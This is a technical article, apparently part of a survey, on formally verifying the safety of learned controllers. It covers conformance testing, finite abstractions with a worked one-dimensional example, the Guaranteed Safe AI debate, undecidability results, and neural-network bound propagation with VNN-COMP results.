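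For example, suppose a vehicle drifts 1 metre to the left or right in its first step and, without steering, stays there in the second. In a faulty model, it swaps sides in the second step. For any fixed steering command, the model and the vehicle have the same two possible positions at each step, so the model is reachset-conformant. But if the policy steers back by the drift it observed, the real vehicle returns to the centre, while the modelled one ends up 2 metres to one side. If there is a pothole in the centre, the policy passes a safety check on the model, but the real vehicle hits the pothole.

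A model checker follows the closed loop one transition at a time, so its model should reproduce each recorded transition, meaning that the next state equals f(x, u, w) for some w in W. This is close to what Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff call simulation conformance, which requires measurements of the full state. When they fitted a pendulum model for reachset conformance only, about 99 per cent of new runs stayed within the model's ranges, but it could not reproduce any of the runs in full.

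### Why a good fit is not a proof

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that no finite set of recordings can certify exact conformance. They can only bound the chance that a new run fits. With b fitted bounds and n independent recordings, this chance is on average:

probability that a new run fits ≥ 1 − b / (n + 1)

A stricter version also limits the risk that the recordings were unrepresentative. For the pendulum, which has five bounds, 500 recordings are enough to conclude that at least 95 per cent of new runs fit the model, with less than a one-in-a-million risk of error. Reaching 98 per cent takes about 1,160 recordings. Each pendulum run in the experiments lasts half a second, so an hour contains 7,200 stretches of that length. At 98 per cent, about 144 of them could fall outside the model. The proof does not cover those stretches, although the pendulum may still behave safely in them.

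The brake data give much weaker support. With six bounds and six recordings, the formula guarantees at best a one-in-seven chance that a new run fits. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that a useful figure would need many more tests and more varied commands, since all eight runs used the same pressure command. The runs also used the same disc and pads.

Like other guarantees from samples, these figures hold only while later runs come from the same distribution as the recordings. Retraining the policy can break this assumption, because a new policy takes the plant into different states. Processing the data can also narrow the guarantee. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff smoothed the recordings of an industrial robot before fitting its model, so their guarantee covers the smoothed signals but not jolts so brief that the smoothing removed them.

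Even if a disturbance set starts out large, shrinking it with data can make the safety guarantee probabilistic. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) starts with a cautious set and uses data to contract it to a smaller, "high-confidence" one. This makes the predictions less conservative, but the smaller set is correct only with a stated probability.

A proof that uses a fitted W is still deterministic in form, because it shows that the plant never enters U if every disturbance lies in W. The data support only the assumption that every disturbance lies in W.

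### When the disturbance set is too large

When data are scarce, engineers can add a margin to W. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend doing this after a design change, using engineering judgement to set the margin, until new measurements arrive. However, a large enough margin makes safety impossible to guarantee.

Suppose a vehicle must stay within m metres of the centre of its lane. In each step, wind can push it sideways by up to w metres. The position sensor can be wrong by up to e metres, and steering commands take effect k steps late. To be generous, let a single command shift the vehicle by any distance. A command aimed at the centre can then miss by the sensor error plus every push that arrives before the command has taken effect, so a safe controller can exist only if:

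e + (k + 1) × w ≤ m

With m = 1, e = 0.2, w = 0.1 and a delay of three steps, the left side is 0.6 and a safe controller exists. With a delay of nine steps, as in the brake, the left side is 1.2, and no policy can keep the vehicle in its lane, regardless of training. If the steering has limited strength, w must also be no larger than the greatest shift the steering can produce in one step.

A proof may fail because of the specification rather than the policy. Methods such as that of Oh and colleagues can check the specification before training by finding the states from which at least one policy is safe. If those states do not include all of X₀, engineers can lower the permitted speed or wind, buy a better sensor, or shorten the delay. They can also describe the disturbance in more detail, for example by specifying that a gust cannot reverse direction within one step. They should not shrink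 W just to make the proof succeed, since the actual wind would be unchanged.

Rough equations have a similar drawback, because W has to be large enough to cover their errors. When Lützow, Urbano and colleagues replaced the physical equations for the brake pressure with a small neural network, the predicted range became wider.

### Cameras and lidar

Everything so far assumes that the policy takes a few numbers as input, such as position and speed. A policy that drives from a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 numbers, which depend on the vehicle's state but also on sunlight, shadows, dirt on the lens and the colour of a pedestrian's coat. A proof needs the set of all images that the camera could produce in each state, and no equation gives that set for a real street.

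Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, is somewhat easier to model. In a room with known flat walls, geometry gives the length of each beam. Glass, rain and dark surfaces outdoors can weaken or divert the reflection, so W must include missing and false readings there as well as small errors.

The simplest specification lets every pixel change by a small amount. It suits verification tools, but it includes speckle patterns that no camera produces and excludes a shadow that heavily darkens one corner of the image. A proof for this specification shows that the network tolerates slight noise on a particular image, which is another proxy for safety on the road.

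Researchers have developed three main alternatives. One treats the camera and the network that interprets its images as a single sensor that estimates the state with bounded error. The proof then concerns only the estimate, and labelled images supply evidence for the bound. The bound should usually depend on the state. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels views a car 2 metres wide. The car's width in the image is 1,000 × 2 / distance, which is 40 pixels at 50 metres and 20 pixels at 100 metres. A one-pixel error in this width shifts the estimated distance by about 1.3 metres when the car is 50 metres away and 5 metres when it is 100 metres away. A constant bound would therefore be too small for distant cars or needlessly large for near ones.

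Another approach is to write out the geometry of a simple scene, such as the painted edges of a runway, and calculate the image from the aircraft's position. This gives an actual set of images for the proof, but only for scenes that contain nothing beyond that geometry.

The third approach trains a second neural network to generate images from the state and a few extra numbers that represent lighting and texture. Engineers connect this generator to the policy and verify the two networks together. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges. If the generator cannot produce an image of low sun on a wet road, the proof does not cover that scene, so the generator needs a conformance test. All three approaches still depend on an assumption about images, though they make it explicit.

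### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether models of the physical world can support guarantees at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for obtaining safety guarantees for advanced AI systems. The framework has three parts, as co-author Nora Ammann summarises in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its outputs, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. In a control problem, the world model corresponds to f and W, and the specification to U.

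Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure but had no proof about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Dickson also argues that a prover would need detailed data about initial conditions, which is often unobtainable, and that self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing despite millions of dollars of investment.

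Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model but replies that the model can be sound without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a proof can start from a range of initial states instead of a precise measurement. In a reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can limit the probability of harm.

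These replies answer the claim that a proof needs a perfect model, but they do not show that a sound model is available for any particular plant. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that its error has no certified bound. Without such a bound, the simulation cannot support a deterministic guarantee.

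A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. The objection has some force, but feasibility depends on the plant. Engineers have equations for a brake with only a few uncertain terms, and they can record many stops. They have nothing similar for the human body, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals need are far beyond current science. The commenter also says that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring would still be useful, because the proof holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can detect some departures from them.

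Ammann similarly recommends the approach for domains that are scientifically well understood and don't have chaotic dynamics, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do. By this criterion, an electricity grid is a better candidate than a car driving among pedestrians.

The main public programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, has since put software ahead of physical systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme, which Dalrymple originally directed, with £59 million. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems, because AI was advancing faster than expected and work on software brings results sooner. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann,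 now the director, confirmed that cybersecurity would come first, followed by richer systems, including physical ones, as the tools mature. ARIA's current call for proposals is for security-critical software.

ARIA's reasons for the change concern speed, so it has not conceded that physical models cannot work. But the programme's first results will come from software, where Dickson already accepts that proofs are useful, so they will do little to settle the dispute about the physical world.

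The two sides are closer on where the difficulty lies. Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems but sees many of the greatest challenges earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search grows, and calls for tools that help people audit them. Making proofs easier to produce does not reduce the number of recordings needed to support a disturbance set.

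## Building a finite abstraction and checking it

Once U, X₀, f and W are defined, the safety claim is exact, but it covers infinitely many states. Model checkers therefore search a finite abstraction, a graph of cells. A result for this graph holds for the plant model only if the transitions between cells follow the right rule.

### From a plant model to a graph of cells

The procedure has four steps:

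1. Cut the state space into finitely many cells, usually boxes in a grid. The cells must cover every state, so one or more extra cells stand for everything outside the grid.
2. For each cell C, find a set A(C) that contains every action the policy may take anywhere in C. Add a transition from C to a cell C′ whenever some state in C can reach C′ under some action in A(C) and some disturbance in W.
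3. Mark each cell that touches X₀ as a starting cell and each cell that touches U as unsafe. Then search the graph exactly as in the five-state example.
4. If the search reaches an unsafe cell, find out whether the plant model can really follow the path. If it can't, split some cells and repeat.

Finding A(C) for a large neural network is itself hard, so some designers choose policies that avoid the problem. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that round their inputs, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a cell.

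No tool can try every state in a cell for step 2. Instead, it calculates a box that contains all possible next states and adds a transition to every cell that the box touches. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, do this by following only the centre of the cell and bounding how far the other states can end up from it. Suppose a plant has one state variable, which changes at a rate g(x, u) plus a disturbance of at most w. If a cell extends a distance r to either side of its centre, then after a time step of length τ its states lie within r′ of the centre's new position:

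r′ = e^(Lτ) × r + w × (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L

Here L is a nonzero upper bound on the derivative of g with respect to x. The first term stretches or shrinks the cell, and the second adds up the disturbances during the step.

### Why extra transitions are harmless

Take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the closed loop that starts in X₀ and has every disturbance in W. The search reaches a cell containing each of these states, by induction:

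- **Start:** The cells cover every state, so x₀ lies in some cell C₀. This cell touches X₀, which makes it a starting cell.
- **Step:** Suppose the search has reached a cell Cₜ that contains xₜ. The action π(xₜ) belongs to A(Cₜ), and wₜ belongs to W. The graph therefore has a transition from Cₜ to a cell Cₜ₊₁ that contains xₜ₊₁, and the search follows it.

If some xₜ were in U, the cell Cₜ would touch U, and the search would have reached an unsafe cell. So if the search reaches no unsafe cell, no run of the plant model ever enters U.

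The proof requires every real step to have a matching abstract step. A "safe" verdict is still correct however many transitions the graph contains that the plant cannot follow. An unnecessarily large disturbance set, a loose value of r′ and a box drawn around a curved region all add such transitions. They may cause the checker to raise a false alarm about a safe controller, but they cannot make it pass an unsafe one.

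A missing transition is far more serious, because it may be the only one that leads to a crash. Rounding in computer arithmetic can remove a transition, so a sound tool rounds every bound outwards. Abstractions built from samples can also miss transitions.

### A worked example

Consider a plant with one state variable:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 0.1

The state x is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2, and the plant may start anywhere from −2 to 2. Without control, x moves 20 per cent further from zero at each step. The policy takes the action −1 when x is above 0.5, +1 when x is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise. It stands in for a trained network, but is simple enough to check by hand.

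Start with two cells of width 2, one on each side of zero. In the right-hand cell the policy may take either 0 or −1, and the abstraction does not record which action belongs to which state. It therefore allows the action 0 at x = 2:

1.2 × 2 + 0 + 0.1 = 2.5

This adds a transition to the unsafe region, and the check fails. The counterexample is spurious, because the policy takes −1 at x = 2 and the next state is at most 1.5.

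We now use eight cells of width 0.5 and assign each boundary point to the cell nearer zero. The policy takes a single action in each cell. The table lists the four cells to the right of zero, and the other four are their mirror images.

| Cell | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 1.5 to 2 | −1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

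In the last row, for example, the centre of the cell moves from 1.75 to 1.1. The distance from the centre to the edge grows from 0.25 to 0.3, and the disturbance adds 0.1, so the next states lie within 0.4 of 1.1.

No cell has a transition out of the range from −2 to 2, so this range is an invariant set. The closed loop is therefore safe for unlimited time from every permitted start. The verifier of Kresse and colleagues also proves safety for unlimited time by finding such a set. The table also shows that the plant leaves the outermost cells after one step and never returns.

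The proof still holds under a much stronger disturbance, up to w = 0.6. The outermost cell sets this limit because its largest next state is 1.2 × 2 − 1 + w = 1.4 + w, which must not exceed 2. With a larger w, the plant itself can leave the safe range from x = 2, so no sound method could prove it safe.

This abstraction finds the exact limit because its cell boundaries fall where the policy switches. With five cells of width 0.8, one cell runs from 0.4 to 1.2 and contains the switching point 0.5. The abstraction then allows action 0 at x = 1.2, which leads to 1.44 + w, so the proof works only up to w = 0.56. For w between 0.56 and 0.6, the checker rejects a safe controller.

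### Splitting cells where the check fails

Eight cells are more than the example needs. Counterexample-guided refinement, a method from hardware and software verification, starts with a coarse abstraction and splits cells only in response to false alarms. When the abstraction contains a path to the unsafe cell, the method tests whether any real run can follow it. If one can, the controller is unsafe. If none can, the path is a false alarm, and the method splits a cell so that the same path cannot appear again.

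In the two-cell abstraction, the path to the unsafe region uses the action 0. Under that action, the plant can leave the safe range only if 1.2x + 0.1 > 2, so x must be above 1.58. But the policy takes action 0 only when x is at most 0.5. No state meets both conditions, so the path is spurious, and the natural place to split the cell is at 0.5. The new cell from 0.5 to 2 leads only to states between −0.5 and 1.5. After the corresponding split on the left, the abstraction has four cells and the proof succeeds.

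On longer paths, the false alarm often comes from a cell that mixes two groups of states. Real runs reach the first group but cannot continue along the path from there. The path could continue from the second group, but no real run reaches it. Merging the two fast states of the five-state vehicle caused a false alarm of this kind, and splitting them again removes it.

Refinement of a finite system must end, at the latest when each cell contains a single state, but refinement of a continuous plant has no such guaranteed end. Refinement works best when the plant is safe with some margin. If the disturbance limit in the worked example is exactly 0.6, the plant can move from 2 to exactly 2. A tool that rounds this result outwards, even slightly, raises a false alarm no matter how small its cells are.

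When the counterexample is real, the policy has to change. Blocking the last action before the crash is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining affects the whole policy and may introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues instead search backwards from the failure for a step at which a different action allows a safe continuation. They change the policy only in the cells involved, then repeat the check from the earliest step that the change affects. Their method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, a docking manoeuvre and a car moving in two dimensions. It can also end without finding a repair, though a safe one may still exist.

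### Designing a controller on the abstraction

Engineers can also build the abstraction without fixing the policy. They record the successors of each cell under each action, then search the graph for a safe choice of actions. The resulting controller is a table that lists the permitted actions for each cell. To use it on the plant, they add a quantizer, a component that identifies the cell containing the current state.

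Reissig and colleagues prove when this works. Let F₁(x, u) be the set of states that the plant can reach from x under action u, and let F₂(C, u) be the successors of cell C in the abstraction. A relation Q pairs each state with one or more cells. It is a feedback refinement relation if, for every state x paired with a cell C and every action u available in C:

- the plant can take action u in state x
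- F₂(C, u) contains every cell that Q pairs with any state in F₁(x, u)

If such a relation exists, any controller that meets its specification on the abstraction also meets the corresponding specification on the plant. The proof uses the same induction as before, with the table's action in place of π(xₜ). Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse. If connecting every possible controller through the quantizer preserves its behaviour, then Q must be a feedback refinement relation.

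An older notion, the alternating simulation relation, lets the plant's action differ from the abstract one and depend on the exact state. In one example, two plant states share a cell, but one needs action 0 to move on and the other needs action 1. The older relation allows the abstraction to contain a single action that always moves on, but a controller that receives only the cell cannot choose correctly between 0 and 1.

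The word "every" in the second condition also covers sensor error. If a position sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, it may place a vehicle that is 2 centimetres inside one cell in the next cell. Q should therefore pair each state with all the cells that the sensor might report. Adding the error to the plant's motion instead is not enough. Reissig and colleagues give a four-state example in which a controller designed that way never reaches its goal.

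In a larger test, they designed a controller for a vehicle that must patrol forever between two areas of a maze. They divided the state space (two position coordinates and a heading) into about 91,000 cells and let the controller choose among 49 combinations of speed and steering. The program built an abstraction with 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds and found a controller in 0.54 seconds.

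They then repeated the calculation with a looser bound. An uncertain heading makes a fast vehicle's next position uncertain, but not a stationary one's. The original bound accounted for this, while the looser one used the worst value for every action. The resulting abstraction was still sound and had only 16 per cent more transitions, but it had no controller that could complete the task.

Another limitation is that this method can produce only controllers whose action is piecewise constant, as Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) point out in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*. A network whose action varies smoothly with the state does not fit this form.

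### Motion between samples

The states x₀, x₁, x₂, … describe the plant only at the moments when the policy acts. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that discrete-time designs guarantee safety at these sampling instants but not in between. The car at 100 km/h in the earlier example could hit a pedestrian between two instants even though the state at each one is safe.

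Enlarging U by the distance the car travels in one step fixed the problem in that example. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) uses the general form of this margin, Mδ, where M is the plant's maximum speed and δ is the time between samples.

Half this margin is enough if the check covers the samples at both ends of each interval, because the plant is never more than half an interval away from one of them. For the car, it is then 1.4 metres instead of 2.8. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) uses a margin of this form for mechanical systems:

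margin = (input bound × sampling period) / 2 + grid parameter

When the input is a velocity, the first term is half the distance the plant can travel in one period. The second term accounts for the grid size.

Kresse and colleagues calculate a "tube" for each box of states instead of using a uniform margin. The tube contains every state the plant can visit before the next action, and they check that it does not touch U. Because the tube depends on the action taken in that box, a slow manoeuvre doesn't need as large a margin as a fast one.

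Shortening the time step also reduces the motion between samples, but it can make the abstraction much less precise. Suppose a vehicle drifts at most 1 centimetre per step and each cell is 50 centimetres wide. A vehicle at the edge of one cell can enter the next in a single step. The abstraction stores only which cell the vehicle is in, so it allows the vehicle to be at the far edge already and cross again at the next step. The abstract vehicle can therefore move one cell per step, which is 50 times as fast as the real one.

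*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect in two dimensions. After two short steps, the abstract system can be in any of 12 cells, three of which touch an obstacle. After one step twice as long, it can be in only four cells, none of which touches the obstacle. The method lets the controller choose between short and long steps, since long steps alone make it less flexible.

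A trained policy usually acts at a fixed rate, but a verifier can follow it for several steps before rounding the result back to cells. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Cai, Fan and Bak did this for a controller that acts 20 times a second and contains a convolutional network, a type often used for images. They divided the state space into a 100 × 100 grid and ran 5,000 simulations in each cell to find failures. They then analysed several control steps at a time as a single combined network, reporting results for up to three. Analysing more steps at once proved more cells safe but made the network larger. The work took 374 GPU-hours and left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided.

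### Finite models that stay close to the plant

Another approach uses a finite model that is slightly wrong but whose error has a known limit. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008) represent the plant by a grid of points. For each point and action, they calculate where the plant would be after one time step and round the result to a nearby grid point.

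The plant and the finite model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if there is a relation between their states with three properties:

- related states are at most ε apart
- for every step of the plant from a related pair, the model has a step under the same action that leads to another related pair
- for every step of the model from a related pair, the plant has such a step too

The finite model is built so that each run of the plant has a companion model run that stays within ε of it at every sample. Because the model may not reproduce the plant's behaviour exactly, checking it against the original safe set would be unsound, so engineers shrink the safe set by ε. If the model's state is always more than ε away from the unsafe set U, the plant's state cannot be in U. False alarms are limited because whenever the model comes within ε of U, the plant can come within 2ε of U.

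The approach needs stability, because the rounding errors accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two runs by λ, and rounding adds up to η. An error e then becomes at most:

λe + η

If λ is below 1, an error that starts below η / (1 − λ) never exceeds that value. If λ is above 1, the error can grow without limit. In the worked example λ is 1.2, so ten steps multiply an initial error by about 6, and rounding during those steps can add another 26η. After 50 steps, the initial error has grown about 9,000-fold. A large enough ε can cover a short, fixed number of steps, but no fixed ε can cover an unlimited number.

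Girard and colleagues require incremental stability, which means that any two runs with the same sequence of actions converge, wherever they start. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that every nonlinear control system with this property over its whole state space has an approximately bisimilar model of any chosen precision.

When stability is weak, a precise model can still require a very fine grid. Girard and colleagues applied their method to an electronic voltage converter in which differences between runs shrink by only about 0.7 per cent per step. The grid parameter η had to be 145 times smaller than the precision ε. With η at about 0.018, ε was 2.6, far larger than the 0.4 by 0.1 region in which the controller was supposed to keep the state. They say a model this imprecise has no practical use.

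The requirement is even stricter for a trained policy, because the definition compares runs under the same actions, while a policy may output different actions in two nearby states. In the worked example, the policy outputs 0 at x = 0.49 and −1 at x = 0.51. Without disturbances, the next states are 0.588 and −0.388, so a difference of 0.02 grows to nearly 1. The eight-cell over-approximation still proves this closed loop safe, because it tracks all the states in a cell and does not require them to stay close.

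Yu and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Robust approximate symbolic models for a class of continuous-time uncertain nonlinear systems*, consider incremental stability a restrictive assumption. They add a feedback controller that steers the plant towards the run of the finite model, which can keep the two close even if the plant is not incrementally stable by itself. Their bound on the distance between the two also holds between samples. However, the feedback controller uses some of the available control input, which leaves less for planning with the finite model.

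### No method decides every case

Better refinement cannot guarantee an answer for every system. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a heater turning on and off. Whether a general hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system in finite time. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that this holds even for some simple kinds of hybrid system. The problem is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, and for a few other restricted classes.

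Safety is undecidable for closed loops with neural-network controllers, even when the plant is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by making a network run a program with two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero, and these instructions are enough to express any computation. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The plant feeds these outputs back as the next inputs. If the unsafe states are those in which the program has reached its last line, the closed loop is unsafe exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide halting for all such programs, so none can decide safety for all such closed loops.

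This construction needs exact arithmetic and counters of unlimited size, which no physical machine has. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that reachability remains undecidable without exactness, for "robust" hybrid systems in which any run close enough to a permitted one is also permitted. Reachability can also remain undecidable under a time limit. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves this for a class of hybrid systems that can fit computations of any length into a single unit of time. A digital controller that acts at a fixed rate cannot do this, since it takes only finitely many steps in a given time.

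These results rule out a general verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish, but some controllers can still be proved safe, as the worked example shows. For some plants, including simple models of adaptive cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a search will eventually find a failure if one exists. If the controller is safe, the same search can run forever, so a long search that finds no failure does not prove the controller safe.

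### The number of cells

In practice, the number of cells usually becomes a problem long before undecidability does. With 100 divisions per dimension, a plant with d state variables has 100^d cells. The table gives the time to visit each cell once at a billion cells per second.

| State variables | Example | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position and speed on a line | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
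| 4 | CartPole | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | Two vehicles, each with a position and heading in the plane | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 12 | Drone with position, orientation and their rates of change | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

A billion cells per second is very optimistic for a neural network. Cai, Fan and Bak used 374 GPU-hours on a two-dimensional grid, or over two minutes per cell. At that rate, a four-dimensional grid would take one GPU more than 400 years, even though the graph would easily fit on a disk.

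Engineers can reduce the number of cells by exploring only reachable ones, using large cells where the plant is far from danger, and leaving out variables that do not affect safety. Coarser cells alone are not enough, because ten divisions per dimension still give 10¹² cells for the drone, and wider cells cause more false alarms. Halving the width of every cell to reduce those false alarms multiplies the number of cells by 4,096.

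*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats this growth as inherent in finite abstractions. It recommends looking instead for a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the original model is safe without using a graph of cells.

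## Bounding what the network does inside each cell

Building an abstraction requires a set A(C) for each cell C that contains every action the policy can choose in C. The policy in the worked example switches its action at only two points, so A(C) is easy to find by hand. A trained network may have thousands of neurons and change its action many times within one cell. Testing some points in the cell cannot rule out a different action at the points between them. Engineers can calculate bounds on the network's outputs or redesign the controller so that it takes only one action per cell.

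### Interval propagation

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Interval propagation begins with the range of each input over the cell. For every neuron in the first layer, it calculates the smallest and largest sums that inputs in those ranges can produce, then applies ReLU to both. The results are the input ranges for the next layer, and the calculation continues until it reaches the outputs. This is fast and sound, but the ranges can be far too wide. Consider a tiny network that subtracts one neuron from an identical one:

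y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output y is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1], each neuron's output also lies in [0, 1]. Interval propagation stores these two ranges but not that both values come from the same x. It therefore allows one neuron to output 1 while the other outputs 0, and its bound on y is [−1, 1].

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On [0, 0.5] both neurons lie between 0 and 0.5, and on [0.5, 1] both lie between 0.5 and 1, so the bound on each half is [−0.5, 0.5]. With k equal pieces, the bound on each is [−1/k, 1/k], so getting within 0.01 of the true value takes 100 pieces, even for this tiny network.

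Many policies score each available action and take the one with the highest score. A(C) must then include every action that the bounds cannot rule out. Suppose "brake" always scores at least 0.3 more than "accelerate" in some cell, but the calculated bound on the difference is [−0.2, 1.1]. The verifier must then keep "accelerate" in A(C), which may cause a false alarm.

### Linear bounds and branching

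Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers, which keeps some of the information that intervals lose. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the method calculates x − x = 0 and needs no splitting.

The difficult neurons are those whose input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then for any slope α between 0 and 1:

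αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the same network with x in [−1, 1], the upper bound on each neuron is (x + 1)/2. With α = 0.5, the lower bound is x/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and, by symmetry, at least −0.5. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound on y is [−1, 1], no better than interval propagation. The method α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds.

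If the bounds are still too loose, branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can split the cell or split on the sign of a neuron's input. In the example, both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, so their difference is exactly 0 in both cases. Interval propagation would not reach this result, however many pieces the cell was split into. The method stops splitting a case once the bounds are tight enough to decide it.

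Exact solvers treat the sign of each neuron's input as a yes-or-no variable in a system of linear constraints, then either find an input that violates the property or prove that none exists. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of signs, so even a small network with five layers of 20 neurons can have 2^100, or about 10^30. Solvers can usually discard many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Branch-and-bound has the same worst case because it may have to split on every neuron.

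In tests on reinforcement-learning policies, Marzari and colleagues found that bound-propagation methods consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Their survey also compares ways to find all the inputs for which a network violates a property. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one took 13 seconds but found only 91 per cent of the violating region. A proof would also have to account for the remaining 9 per cent.

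### The neural-network verification competition

For each cell, a verifier has to determine whether the network's outputs satisfy a condition for every input in a given region. The annual competition VNN-COMP tests tools on similar questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 13 tools from 11 teams. The benchmarks contain 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The 2025 competition had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

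The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Networks for control are much smaller:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Total time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0.6 hours |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 0.3 hours |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 6 hours |
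| Taxiing an aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 hours |

The taxiing network has only four inputs because it includes a generator that produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings.

α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and its developers also use exact solving for smaller networks. Two researchers built the second-place entry, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, still finished ninth. It searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds without branching.

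A highly ranked tool can still return "safe" verdicts that are not proofs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, estimates output ranges from samples, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Some other tools have an optional mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone relying on a verdict should therefore check which method produced it.

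The time limits are also longer than is practical for each cell in a grid. The collision-avoidance benchmark allows an average of just under two minutes per question, and at that rate one machine would need 3.7 years to check a million cells. Most cells should be much easier, but a few hard ones can take up most of the total time.

### Following the closed loop with sets

Bounds on the network alone do not show where the plant goes. Reachability tools combine them with the plant's motion, usually without dividing the whole state space into cells:

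1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Bound the network's actions over the current set.
3. Calculate a new set that contains every state the plant can reach in one control period under those actions and the permitted disturbances.
4. Check that no state in the new set, or on the way to it, is unsafe. Then repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

The result is a proof for a fixed number of steps. The main difficulty is that the sets tend to grow, even when the real states converge.

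For example, take the plant from the worked example without its disturbance, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, and suppose that the network outputs u = −0.7x. The next state is then 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at each step. A tool that stores separate ranges for x and u loses the connection between them. If x lies within r of zero, u lies within 0.7r, and the tool has to allow for the worst combination:

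1.2r + 0.7r = 1.9r

After ten steps, the calculated range is over 600 times as wide as at the start, while the real one has shrunk to a thousandth of its original width. If the tool instead records that u is within ε of −0.7x, the new range is 0.5r + ε, which approaches 2ε over repeated steps. Reachability tools therefore use sets that preserve such relationships, such as Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error.

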